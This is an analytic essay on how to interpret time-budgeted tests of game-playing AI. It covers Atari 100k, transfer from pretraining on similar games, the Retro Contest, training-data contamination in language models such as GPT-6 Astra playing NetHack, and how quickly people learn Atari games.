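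Atari 100k normally leaves out sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action to make memorising a sequence of moves less effective. The Brute, an algorithm that memorises such sequences, had 125 times the Atari 100k budget. Memorising may work less well in two hours of play, but the benchmark's rules don't prevent it. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF with sticky actions and found no significant loss in performance, so this weakness in the benchmark doesn't seem to account for BBF's results.

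### Human records

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that the tester's scores may understate what people can do. In some games, the best human scores are far higher than the tester's. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), human world records have a mean normalised score of 1,230, compared with 112 for a leading program called LBC. A few games with almost unlimited scores dominate both means. On a scale that sets the human world record in each game to 100% and caps extreme values, LBC averages 77%.

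LBC is thus more than a hundred times better than the tester by one average, but it still falls short of the best human players. Researchers call scores above 1 "superhuman", meaning better than one professional tester after two hours of practice.

The professional tester is a more suitable standard for a test of learning speed than a record holder, who may have practised a single game for years. The tester and the agents played for roughly the same time, but only the tester had earlier experience of games.

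### Two hours and a hundred hours

A high score on Atari 100k shows that a program can learn games of a known kind quickly from scratch, after its developers have refined it on such games. In two hours of play, such a program does about as well as a practised human, at least in games with frequent rewards. DQN needed hundreds of times as much play for similar results, so this is a large improvement in sample efficiency.

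The Montezuma criterion allows 54 times the Atari 100k budget, and BBF keeps improving with more play. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained it for a million decisions, or about 18 hours of play, it matched Rainbow's performance after 20 million. SPR and SR-SPR, two of its predecessors, had levelled off by then. But extra hours help only if the agent finds some reward to learn from, and BBF has no special method for finding it, so its score on the 26 games gives little reason to expect it to reach 24 rooms in 100 hours.

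The benchmark also doesn't measure whether learning one game makes the next one easier to learn. BBF starts each game with random weights, so even after mastering Pong, it has to learn again in Breakout that it should hit the ball.

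## Transfer between games and the effect of pretraining on similar ones

The usual Atari protocol trains a new agent for each game, so it doesn't test transfer. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complain in *Gotta Learn Fast* that reinforcement learning researchers tend to "train on the test set", because they report an agent's score on the same game it practised. To measure transfer, researchers have to train an agent on some games, then compare it with an agent that starts from scratch on a game neither has played.

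The comparison matters because a slow learner can pass a test with a loose budget by practising on similar games first.

### Measures of transfer

Researchers can compare a pretrained agent with one trained from scratch in three ways:

- Performance before any practice (researchers call it zero-shot performance) is the pretrained agent's score when it first meets the new game. An agent from scratch plays more or less at random at that point.
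- Practice saved is how much sooner the pretrained agent reaches a set score. If the agent from scratch needs 50 hours and the pretrained one needs 30, the earlier training saved 20 hours, or 40%.
- Final score compares the two agents after equal practice on the new game.

Earlier training can also make an agent worse on any of these measures, which researchers call negative transfer. Pretraining can also help on one measure but not another. For example, a pretrained agent may start far ahead of one without pretraining but finish level with it, if the second agent only needed longer to learn the same things.

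*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) measures transfer as an agent's average score over all its training on the new game, expressed as a percentage of the average for an agent trained only on that game. Both fast early learning and a high final score raise this percentage. A result of 100% means that the earlier training made no difference.

### Actor-Mimic and progressive networks

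In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a separate DQN on each of 13 Atari games and then trained one large network to choose the same actions as these experts. They removed the network's last layer and used the rest as the starting point for learning seven other games. The table compares this network with a DQN that started from random weights, after 2 million frames (about 9 hours of play) and after 10 million (about 46 hours).

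| Game | 9 hours, from scratch | 9 hours, pretrained | 46 hours, from scratch | 46 hours, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 5.3 | 102 | 259 | 311 |
| Video Pinball | 8,549 | 25,821 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| Star Gunner | 469 | 302 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| Krull | 6,193 | 7,279 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| Road Runner | 988 | 5,119 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
| Gopher | 579 | 613 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
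| Robotank | 7.0 | 4.5 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

The scores are noisy. In Video Pinball, the pretrained network's score fell from 111,074 to 34,908 and then rose to 123,337 within the last 3 million frames. But the overall pattern is plausible. Breakout and Video Pinball both involve keeping a ball in play, as does Pong, which was one of the 13 earlier games. In Road Runner, the pretrained network scored five times as high as the network without pretraining after nine hours but had no advantage after 46. The earlier training slowed learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the collection.

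Parisotto and colleagues estimate that pretraining saved up to 5 million frames, or about 23 hours, in the three games where it helped most. In Star Gunner, this saving required a second version of the network, which also learned to predict the experts' internal signals. That version passed 18,000 points after 3 million frames, while the DQN trained from scratch was still at about 16,000 after 8 million.

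The savings required a lot of pretraining. The large network trained on 4 million frames of each of the 13 earlier games, about 240 hours of play in total, not counting the training of the experts. More pretraining wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Parisotto and colleagues found that a network trained for too long on the earlier games transferred less well.

When a network continues training on a new game (fine-tuning), it overwrites some of what it had learned. To avoid this, Rusu and colleagues freeze the old networks and add a new one with random weights for each new game. The new network receives the old networks' internal signals as extra inputs and can learn to use or ignore them.

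In one study, agents trained on up to three earlier games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and were tested on 12 others chosen at random, with up to 160 million frames, or about 740 hours, per run. With all three earlier games, the mean transfer score was 141% and the median 116%. Transfer was positive in eight of the 12 games and negative in two. Ordinary fine-tuning after one earlier game averaged 133%, with a median of 110%, but it helped in only five games.

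When Rusu and colleagues replaced the trained old network with a frozen random one, the median fell to 95%, so the gains came from what the old networks had learned rather than the extra size. However, they averaged only the best three of 25 runs with different settings, so the figures show how the method performs when it goes well.

Good features from an old game can also hold an agent back in a new one. Transfer was worst when the new network relied entirely on the old networks for vision and learned no new visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features were good enough for the agent to learn quickly at first, but led it to settle for a mediocre strategy.

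### One network for dozens of games

Later researchers pretrained on many more games. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of DQN agents at every stage of learning, from 41 Atari games. The recordings contain 4.1 billion steps, which is about 76,000 hours of play, or almost nine years, if each step is one decision. The network learns to predict the recorded actions and the points that follow, and during play the program steers it towards actions associated with high scores.

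The network reached an interquartile mean of 126% of the human reference on those 41 games. This shows that one network can learn to play many games, but all 41 were in its training data. To test transfer, Lee and colleagues held out five games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The network needed fine-tuning on a million recorded steps of each game, about 18.5 hours of play. They leave open whether such a network could play a new game with no further training.

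Every pretrained network tested did better on the held-out games than a program trained from scratch on the same million steps, and larger versions of the main network did better than smaller ones. But the program trained from scratch used a different learning method, conservative Q-learning, so comparing it with the main network doesn't separate the benefit of pretraining from that of a better method. Conservative Q-learning also did better with pretraining than without it, and this comparison keeps the learning method the same.

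The 18.5 hours of recordings also aren't comparable to 18.5 hours of play. Lee and colleagues sampled the million steps evenly from all of a DQN agent's training, so many of them show an agent that already had hundreds of hours of practice. The network could copy strategies the DQN agent had already found. Under a time budget, these recordings should probably count as the full amount of play that produced them, about 926 hours per game.

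In Lee and colleagues' experiments, conservative Q-learning didn't improve with larger networks, and its results on the held-out games got sharply worse. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) challenges this finding. A scaled-up version of Q-learning, trained on recordings from 40 games, beat imitation-style networks with up to 200 million parameters, in some cases with only half as many parameters. The comparison measured how well one network plays many games it has trained on, so on its own it is little evidence of how fast the network would learn a new one.

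### Pretraining with two hours of play

Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested pretraining under the Atari 100k budget. Their program, XTRA, builds on EfficientZero and works in these steps:

1. For each earlier game, train a separate "teacher" on recorded play.
2. Train one network to reproduce the predictions of all the teachers.
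3. Let that network play the new game for 100,000 decisions, and keep training it on the old recordings at the same time so that it doesn't forget them.
4. At intervals, check whether the changes that each old game calls for in the network agree with those the new game calls for, and give less weight to the old games that conflict.

Across ten games, XTRA, pretrained on four other games of the same type each time, scored an average of 23% higher than EfficientZero trained from scratch. The average gain was 36% on shooting games and 11% on maze games. Centipede had the largest gain, at 71%, but scores fell by 18% on Amidar and 5% on Wizard of Wor. The advantage was largest early in training.

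Pretraining and the old recordings worked well only in combination. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network without the old recordings, the average gain was only 4%. The average was 4% below EfficientZero's when they kept the recordings but started from random weights.

Before any practice on the new game, XTRA's scores averaged 23% of what EfficientZero reached after two hours. That figure overstates how much transferred from the earlier games, because random play also scores points. XTRA started at 294 points in Alien, where random play gets 228, and at 93 in Assault, where random play gets 222.

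The most useful result for a time-budget test came when Xu and colleagues switched the pretraining games to maze games and then had the network learn the shooting games. It learned them about as fast as EfficientZero did from scratch, so the pretraining gave no clear benefit. It also did no harm, probably because the program could reduce the weight of the maze games.

A further experiment, with eight earlier games and five new ones, gives only limited evidence of strong transfer between dissimilar games. The mean human-normalised score rose from 1.29 to 1.87, but Krull alone accounts for two-thirds of that rise. The median rose only from 0.33 to 0.35, and the score in Seaquest fell by about a third. Xu and colleagues said the games had no discernible properties in common, but in their other experiment they had classed four of them as shooters: the earlier games Carnival, Centipede and Phoenix,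 and the new game Assault.

Parts of the pretrained network were also copied separately to find out what carried over. The part that interprets the screen helped only slightly on its own. Adding the part that predicts how the game will change produced most of the gain. Knowledge of how shooting games behave therefore seems to have helped more than knowledge of how they look.

### Altered versions of a familiar game

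Researchers can change a game slightly to test whether an agent has learned less about it than its score suggests. Rusu and colleagues moved agents between versions of Pong with a flipped, zoomed, recoloured or noisy picture. Agents that could retrain their whole network learned the new version faster than agents trained from scratch, with a mean transfer score of 181%. When only the last layer could change, the median transfer score was 7%, and most of the agents never learned the new version.

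After a left-right flip, the network could reuse its ability to detect the ball and paddle but had to relearn most of its responses to their positions. A person who had learned Pong would probably need a few seconds to adjust.

Many Atari games have built-in modes that change the rewards, the opponents or some of the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that experiments by Farebrother and colleagues in 2018 showed that a trained agent can fail after changes this small. An agent that fails at first may still learn the new mode quickly, so researchers have to measure its initial performance and its learning speed separately.

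In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents and people on simplified versions of games the agents had trained on. The agents' scores dropped sharply, while people's did not. The agents had apparently relied on shortcuts that worked only in the original versions.

Testers could check a result on Montezuma's Revenge by moving the keys and swapping some rooms. An agent that had learned how the game works should then need little extra practice, while one that had memorised a route would have to start almost from the beginning.

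### The Retro Contest

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), a public competition, let contestants train their programs on any games or data they liked, including similar games. Each program then had a fixed budget of one million timesteps on each of several levels it had never seen. A timestep is four frames, so the budget was about 18.5 hours of play per level.

The contest used *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a series of platform games in which the player runs and jumps through each level, mostly to the right. Nichol and colleagues had prepared 58 levels from three Sonic games and set 11 of them aside for testing. Most of the objects and scenery in the test levels also appear in the training levels, but the layouts differ. An agent gets up to 9,000 points for distance and up to 1,000 for speed. Its score is the average over all its attempts during the million timesteps, so poor early attempts lower its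 score even if it plays well by the end.

Nichol and colleagues limited practice because an agent with unlimited practice could learn each level from scratch and would have no strong need for transfer. They set the limit at a million timesteps because existing programs could make some progress in that time.

"Gotta Learn Fast" tested two well-known learning algorithms, Rainbow and PPO, on Sonic the Hedgehog games, each with and without pretraining on the 47 training levels. It also tested JERK, a simple script that never looks at the screen. JERK runs right, jumps now and then, backs up when it gets stuck, and replays the sequences of moves that scored highest. For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour.

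| Player | Average over the budget | Score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| PPO, pretrained | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, pretrained | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| JERK | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| People, one hour per level | 7,438 | not reported |

Pretraining more than doubled PPO's average but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, and by the end of the budget Rainbow did equally well with or without it. Pretraining also changed which program had the higher average. Rainbow learned the levels much faster than PPO from scratch, but PPO averaged higher after both had practised on similar levels. Someone who saw only the pretrained results would have wrongly concluded that PPO was the faster learner.

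The effect of pretraining varied a lot between levels. In the second act of Green Hill Zone, pretraining raised PPO's average from 2,478 to 8,769, slightly above the human average of 8,166. The training levels included the other two acts of that zone. In Star Light Zone, PPO's average fell from 2,134 to 1,445, though the pretrained version had caught up by the end. Pretrained Rainbow did worse than Rainbow trained from scratch on four of the 11 levels.

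PPO needed hundreds of millions of timesteps to finish learning the training levels, but the benefit for the test levels stopped growing after about 50 million. Those 50 million timesteps are still about 926 hours of practice on similar levels before a test of 18.5 hours. PPO's score before any practice on the test levels hardly improved after the first few million timesteps of pretraining, so most of the pretraining helped it learn new levels rather than play them without practice.

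In the contest, 229 teams submitted programs, which a public leaderboard ranked on five levels. Contestants could adjust their programs to those levels, so OpenAI used 11 new levels by skilled designers for the final. The ranking of the top ten changed only a little from the leaderboard to the final.

| Entry | Final score | Pretrained on other levels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 | yes |
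| mistake | 4,446 | no |
| aborg | 4,430 | yes |
| OpenAI's PPO | 4,070 | yes |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,843 | yes |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,498 | no |

The winning team used a pretrained PPO with colour images, more button combinations and a bonus for reaching new places. The third-place entrant, working alone, also pretrained PPO and added levels from Sonic games for other consoles. But the runner-up, a team called "mistake", started from scratch with a carefully tuned Rainbow and finished only 5% behind the winner. The team had tried pretraining, but it made their program worse.

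OpenAI was pleased that general methods won rather than tricks specific to Sonic, but surprised that some of the best entries were tuned versions of its own programs. The choice of settings mattered about as much as practice on similar levels. The winner scored less than half of the 10,000 possible points.

The contest is still the clearest example of how pretraining affects a test with a fixed budget, because OpenAI measured the same programs with and without pretraining. The contest covers only a narrow kind of transfer, since the rules and controls stayed almost the same from one level to the next.

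### Newer work with larger models

Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that tested 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. More data improved play in the games the models had trained on. More variety helped with related games but only a little with distant ones. Early in training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped them in all the worlds. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in the training games and related ones.

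In another study from 2026, Yi and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate rule-based players of two or three browser games, and tested it on two games it hadn't seen, GeoDash and Doodle Jump. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in GeoDash and 24 of 30 in Doodle Jump, while other methods completed at most 19 and 12. No method completed the second task, because its target was too far away to reach in the 100 steps allowed. The model got further than the others in Doodle Jump (39% against 24%) but not in GeoDash (58% against 60%).

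Developers can also generate large numbers of practice games automatically. In Game2Player, one program adapts web games into 568 training environments for other programs to play. After a model trained on 307 hours of that play, its progress on a separate benchmark, GameWorld, rose from 30% to 53%. It's hard to say how well the skills transfer to different games without knowing how closely the GameWorld games resemble the 568 training environments.

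Some reported transfer is between tasks in the same game. Gamer, another agent from 2026, trained on about 2,400 hours of recorded play, some of it from the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. After further training in that game, its success rate rose from 34% to 80% on one side quest it hadn't practised and from 48% to 84% on another. Luo and colleagues point out that these were new tasks in a familiar game. They also mention REGENT, which needs no fine-tuning for a new game but receives recordings of people or programs playing it.

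### How earlier practice inflates a result

Suppose a learner needs 400 hours to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge from scratch, but only 60 if its developers first let it practise for 5,000 hours on other platform games with ladders, keys and deadly enemies. The table shows how many rooms it can reach with and without this practice, alongside another learner that has memorised the game from recordings. All figures are invented.

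| Hours on the test game | From scratch | After practice on similar games | After memorising the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| 30 | 2 | 14 | 24 |
| 60 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 7 | 24 | 24 |
| 400 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With a budget of 100 hours, the learner fails from scratch and passes after the practice. It learns the same way in both cases, but in the second, most of the learning happens during the practice, which the test doesn't count. A second learner that needs 120 hours from scratch and has had no practice would fail the same test, even though it learns more than three times as fast as the first.

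The budget determines how much help a slow learner needs. If it takes T hours from scratch and the limit is B hours, earlier training has to save at least this share of the time:

share saved = 1 − B/T

A learner that takes 400 hours to learn a game would have to cut that time by 75% to meet a 100-hour limit, and by about 99.9% to meet a 30-minute limit. Practice on similar games is unlikely to produce the larger reduction, so a 30-minute test would exclude this learner, which is the main argument for a tight budget.

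A tight time budget does not exclude a learner that has memorised the game, because it needs no time to learn. It would pass a test of 30 minutes or of a single attempt. Tightening the limit also favours it, since each cut excludes more of the learners that have to learn the game. A learner that needs 120 hours fails a 30-minute test, and so would one that needs only two hours from scratch, even though learning this game that quickly would be extraordinary. To exclude memorisation, testers have to control what is in the training data, alter the game, or use an unpublished one.

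The savings in the invented example are larger than most of the measured ones. In Parisotto and colleagues' best case, Star Gunner, pretraining saved about 5 of 8 million frames, or 63%. Random network distillation visited all 24 rooms in one run of about 7,400 hours, so a pretrained version would have to save almost 99% to fit into 100 hours. No transfer experiment on Atari has come close to that. Pretraining on a handful of games probably isn't enough to pass the Montezuma criterion, though a model also trained on text about games, pictures of them and videos of people playing may save far more.

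Pretraining can save more time on closely related levels. In the Sonic experiments, pretrained PPO averaged 3,128 over the 18.5-hour budget, while PPO from scratch had reached only 1,755 by the end. The pretrained version must have passed that score well before its time ran out. If developers can find or build games as similar to the test game as Sonic levels are to each other, even quite slow learners could easily meet a 100-hour limit.

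### Whether transfer should count as general learning

One can object to calling this inflation, because using old experience to learn new things faster is a large part of what people mean by general learning. Nichol and colleagues say intelligent agents should ideally do this, and the people in their experiment also had two hours of practice on other levels, on top of whatever games they had played before. An agent that gained nothing from 5,000 hours of platform games would be a worse learner than one that benefited, so it would be strange to penalise the one that benefited.

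The total benefit of practice depends on how many other tasks it helps with, which can't be determined from a result on one game. In the invented example, 5,000 hours of practice saved 340 hours on one game. If the learner saved as much on each of 15 new games, it would save 5,100 hours in total, more than it spent practicing. If the practice helps only with Montezuma's Revenge and two or three games like it, the developers have spent 5,000 hours preparing for a test.

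Researchers therefore distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the earlier ones, from far transfer, to tasks that share little with them. The next table lists the experiments roughly from near to far. The Pong, Sonic and mixed Atari figures are averages over all of training, and the others are scores at the end of the budget.

| Earlier training | New task | Mean result (from scratch = 100%) |
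| --- | --- | --- |
| one version of Pong | another version of Pong | 181% |
| 47 Sonic levels (PPO) | new Sonic levels | 210% |
| 47 Sonic levels (Rainbow) | new Sonic levels | 108% |
| four shooting games | another shooting game | 136% |
| four maze games | another maze game | 111% |
| one of three Atari games | 12 Atari games chosen at random | 133% |
| four maze games | shooting games | about 100% |

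The benefit of pretraining doesn't decline smoothly as games become less similar, and the learning program clearly matters too. The mean for the 12 random games also overstates the typical result, since the median was 110%. Still, the largest gains come from nearly identical tasks, and the one comparison that changed only the type of the earlier games found no clear gain when that type didn't match the new game. Zhang and colleagues' study found the same with much larger models, apart from the early benefit of knowing how to use the interface.

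Passing the test through far transfer would be much better evidence of general learning than passing through near transfer, which shows a real but limited ability to learn platform games. Holding out a whole game doesn't guarantee that the transfer is far. Luo and colleagues note that an agent may succeed with navigation or object-handling skills that many games share, without having to work out an unfamiliar rule.

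### What developers need to report

To interpret a pass, people need to know what the system trained on before the test, including the games, the hours of play and the source of the recordings. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a million recorded steps included discoveries made by an agent that had practised for far longer, so the number of steps alone would be misleading.

They also need some idea of how similar the earlier games are to the test game, but researchers have no agreed scale for this. XTRA checks whether two games call for the same changes in the network, which gives a rough number that depends on the network. A more direct method is to remove the most similar games from the pretraining and repeat the test. If the learner in the invented example needed 70 hours instead of 60 without any platform games, its speed would come mostly from general experience. If it needed 350 hours,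 nearly all the time saved would come from near transfer.

Finally, developers should run the same program from scratch, tuned as carefully as the pretrained version, and let it continue past the budget to find out how long it needs. In the Retro Contest, a tuned Rainbow from the team mistake scored 4,446 from scratch, more than the 4,070 of OpenAI's pretrained PPO, while OpenAI's own Rainbow scored 3,498 from scratch. Using 3,498 as the control would have credited pretraining with a gain that better settings could produce alone.

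A full report on the hypothetical learner would give the 60 hours it spent on Montezuma's Revenge, the 5,000 hours it had already spent on other platform games, listed by name, and the 400 hours it needs without that pretraining. The Montezuma criterion requires only the first figure.

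## What language models and people know before they start

Developers can list the games a reinforcement-learning agent practised on and how many hours it played them. A language model's earlier experience is harder to measure because most of it is text. Before it first plays Montezuma's Revenge, the model may have trained on descriptions of the game, including where the keys are and what kills the explorer. People also start with relevant knowledge. Someone who has never played the game still expects a key to open a door. The novelty premise depends on what the model has already learned about this particular game, and the comparison premise depends on whether its prior knowledge resembles a person's.

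### How a model can already know a game

A manual explains the controls, the scoring and the dangers, and a walkthrough also gives the route. A video shows when to jump, but only a model trained on video can learn that from it. Source code contains the exact rules. Montezuma's Revenge has also been a research problem for a decade, and papers about it describe the first room, the keys and the treasure room in detail.

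Reading a short text can replace a lot of practice. A player can learn from one sentence in a walkthrough to save two keys for the treasure room. Agents trained with random network distillation rarely did this, even after 1.6 billion frames. A model that has read the sentence still has to recognise the keys on the screen and time its jumps, but it doesn't have to discover the plan.

Some systems also look things up while they play. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra completed the orc starting area of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, in 40 minutes without dying. It never saw an image of the game, but read the server's network messages and took quest details from the server's database files. The developer compared this to a person spending hours on Wowhead, a website about the game. Tom's Hardware notes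 that the files are arguably better than any website, because the server runs on them. The Montezuma criterion's clause on visual inputs would rule out this kind of help.

Testers could ask a model to describe the rooms of the pyramid before it plays. A detailed, correct answer would show that the game isn't new to it. A poor answer would be weaker evidence that the game is new, because a model might recognise a screen that it can't describe from memory.

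### Experiments with instruction manuals

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, measured what a manual is worth to agents that otherwise learn an Atari game from scratch. Their program uses the manual in three steps:

1. A language model searches the manual for the aim of the game and for what happens when the player hits each of the ten most important objects.
2. A second language model reads these answers and decides whether a player who wants to win should hit the object.
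3. Whenever the agent touches the object during play, the program adds 5 to its reward if the answer was yes and subtracts 5 if it was no.

The agent therefore receives the manual's information only as a few yes-or-no answers. The researchers tested this on three games, withholding the score until the end so that rewards were rare.

| Game | Agent57 | Agent57 with the manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
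| Tennis | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 38 |

In Breakout, Agent57 with the manual needed 8,911 training steps to play as well as it did after a million steps without it, a 112-fold reduction. The reduction was much smaller in Ms. Pac-Man (about twofold) and Tennis (1.67-fold). The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures apply to the withheld score or the ordinary one. With the ordinary score, the manual sped up learning but didn't lead to higher scores. That suggests written advice helps most in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

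In these three games, the agents also got the positions of objects from the console's memory, which a person reading the manual doesn't get. Only the agent for a fourth game, Skiing, worked from the screen alone, and it sometimes missed a flag or confused the skier with a tree. It still did better than the same agent without the manual, but Wu and colleagues reported that it was about 50% behind Agent57, which had used far more frames.

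When the researchers replaced the official manual, which is about two pages long, with the "Gameplay" section of the game's Wikipedia article, the scores stayed the same. For Ms. Pac-Man, that section is less than four lines long. Deleting walkthroughs from a model's training data would therefore not be enough to make a game new to it, because the model could still learn which objects to seek and which to avoid from an encyclopedia entry.

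*Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found large benefits from instructions. Its agents received instructions from a handbook and reached human-level play with about as much training data as people use. The instructions divided each game into smaller skills, and the agents' results depended heavily on how well that division suited the game.

The value of a manual is harder to measure for a language model. *TextAtari* (2025) converts Atari games into text for language models to play, and in one condition the model gets a summary of the manual at the start of each game. The summaries come from manuals in online collections such as AtariAge, so a model tested without a summary may already have read the same pages in training. In that case, the comparison shows only how much a reminder helps. Another condition gives the model an excerpt from a game played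 by a trained agent. The excerpt is at most a few hundred words long, but the agent had to practise until it matched an average human player, and a budget that counts only the model's own play leaves out that practice.

### The NetHack win

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that displays everything as text characters. To win, a player has to retrieve an amulet from deep in the dungeon and offer it to a god, which players call ascending. Death is permanent. Most levels are different in every game, so memorising a map doesn't help much, and players have to know many rules about monsters and items.

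GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026) describes the win in *An LLM Beat NetHack* and believes it is the first recorded by a language model. Kenny had been trying to get models to play the game since at least January and had expected to need a carefully handmade harness, but Astra built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness gave Astra the text of the screen with some added structure, let it send several actions at once, used small programs for tedious steps and kept notes in files. Astra nearly won on its first attempt and succeeded on its third.

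The run was open book, and Astra could look up NetHack's exact rules in the source code, so the run doesn't test learning a new game. It does address the concern that developers put their own understanding of a game into the harness, since Kenny contributed no code. The three attempts don't show whether Astra improved, because a player with a constant one-in-three chance of winning would also need three games on average.

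Access to the rules doesn't make winning trivial. Kenny, who has never ascended, notes that a model can explain a monster or an item perfectly well and then fail to use that knowledge in play. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes an example of the same gap in Minecraft. In a 141-hour test by Vals AI, Astra got further than any other AI system, then put its most valuable items in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed that marked Astra's return point. Astra spent the next several hours doing little except farming potatoes.

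Creepers are among the best-known features of Minecraft, so Astra's training data almost certainly included descriptions of them. Recognising things on the screen seems to have been part of the difficulty, since Astra recorded in its notes that a tall green object was sugar cane and not a creeper. Contamination can make a famous game easier, but a model can still fail at it, so a failure doesn't show that the game was missing from the training data.

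### New games mistaken for familiar ones

Knowledge of old games can also mislead a model. The ARC Prize Foundation made new games for ARC-AGI-3. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in an interview in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that early models often mistook one of them for Battleships or Pac-Man. They then couldn't correct the mistake and kept playing the wrong game. The interviewer recalled a log in which Google's Gemini decided it was probably playing Activision Tennis.

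A test on a famous game can't expose this error, because the model will correctly guess which game it is playing. So a model that does well on Montezuma's Revenge might still waste most of its budget on an unfamiliar platform game by treating it as Montezuma's Revenge.

Language models seem able to avoid the error. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues wrote that a language model would almost certainly fail at a game it hadn't seen before, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict that as a general claim. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them.

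People make a similar mistake. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, showed 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and invisible rewards. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How quickly people learn Atari games

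In most games, though, what people already know helps them greatly. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played. The researchers told them which keys to use and asked them to work out the rest. The players beat random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they reached the professional tester's level in Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner, and were approaching it in Amidar. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to beat the score that a version of DQN reached after 115 hours.

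The comparison with the tester makes the newcomers look somewhat better than they were, because the learning curves record each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average over about 20 games. Even so, 15 minutes is one four-hundredth of the 100 hours that the Montezuma criterion allows. People would need longer to meet that criterion than to learn these four games, because it requires finding 24 rooms, but the 100-hour limit doesn't seem to come from a measurement of how fast people learn.

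Tsividis and colleagues also varied what new players of Frostbite knew before they started:

| Preparation | Average score in the first game | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred animals | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched another player for 86 seconds | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the original manual | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Players without preparation needed about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points. The manual therefore saved people a few minutes, a large share of the time they need but almost nothing compared with 100 hours. A manual can matter far more to a slow learner, as it did to Agent57 in Breakout. The manual gave people no moves to copy, so they probably used it to understand how the game works.

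### The Frostbite argument

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* uses the same game to argue that people and DQN learn different things. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo piece by piece and has to enter it before time runs out. DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's level after 924 hours of play. Two of the paper's authors watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then practised for no more than 20 minutes. They scored 7,810 and 6,710 in their last games, compared with the tester's average of 4,335.

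DQN also relies on the points the game awards for each ice floe, which lead it towards the igloo one step at a time. Without those points, it would have to build a whole igloo by accident before it received any reward. A person can work out from the screen that the igloo is the aim.

After a few minutes of playing Frostbite, a person can play it with a different aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying quickly, touching every ice floe exactly once or beating a friend by only a few points. DQN would need substantial retraining for each of these. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* concludes that people build a model of the game, which they can use for any aim, while DQN learns which action tends to earn points.

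Unlike DQN, a language model can take a new aim from a sentence, so this part of the argument is weaker against current systems. But new aims could help testers detect contamination. A walkthrough of Montezuma's Revenge explains how to reach the treasure room, but it helps a player much less if they have to visit the rooms in an arbitrary order. A model that plays well when given the usual aim but badly when given an unusual one of similar difficulty has probably relied on a route it read about.

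### Removing familiar cues from a game

Dubey and colleagues measured how much people's speed depends on recognising what they see. They made a platform game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, and designed it to pose an exploration problem like the one in Montezuma's Revenge. They redrew the game in several ways but left the layout and rewards unchanged. A separate group of 120 people played each version, and their only instruction was to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

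| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Ladders and platforms hidden among similar textures | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects (coins that kill, a ladder that looks like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Each ladder and platform looks different, also among textures | 7.6 | 14.8 |
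| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were plain blocks. The single changes that hurt players most were those that hid which things were objects or stopped players from assuming that similar things behave alike. Hiding what a particular object is for hurt them less.

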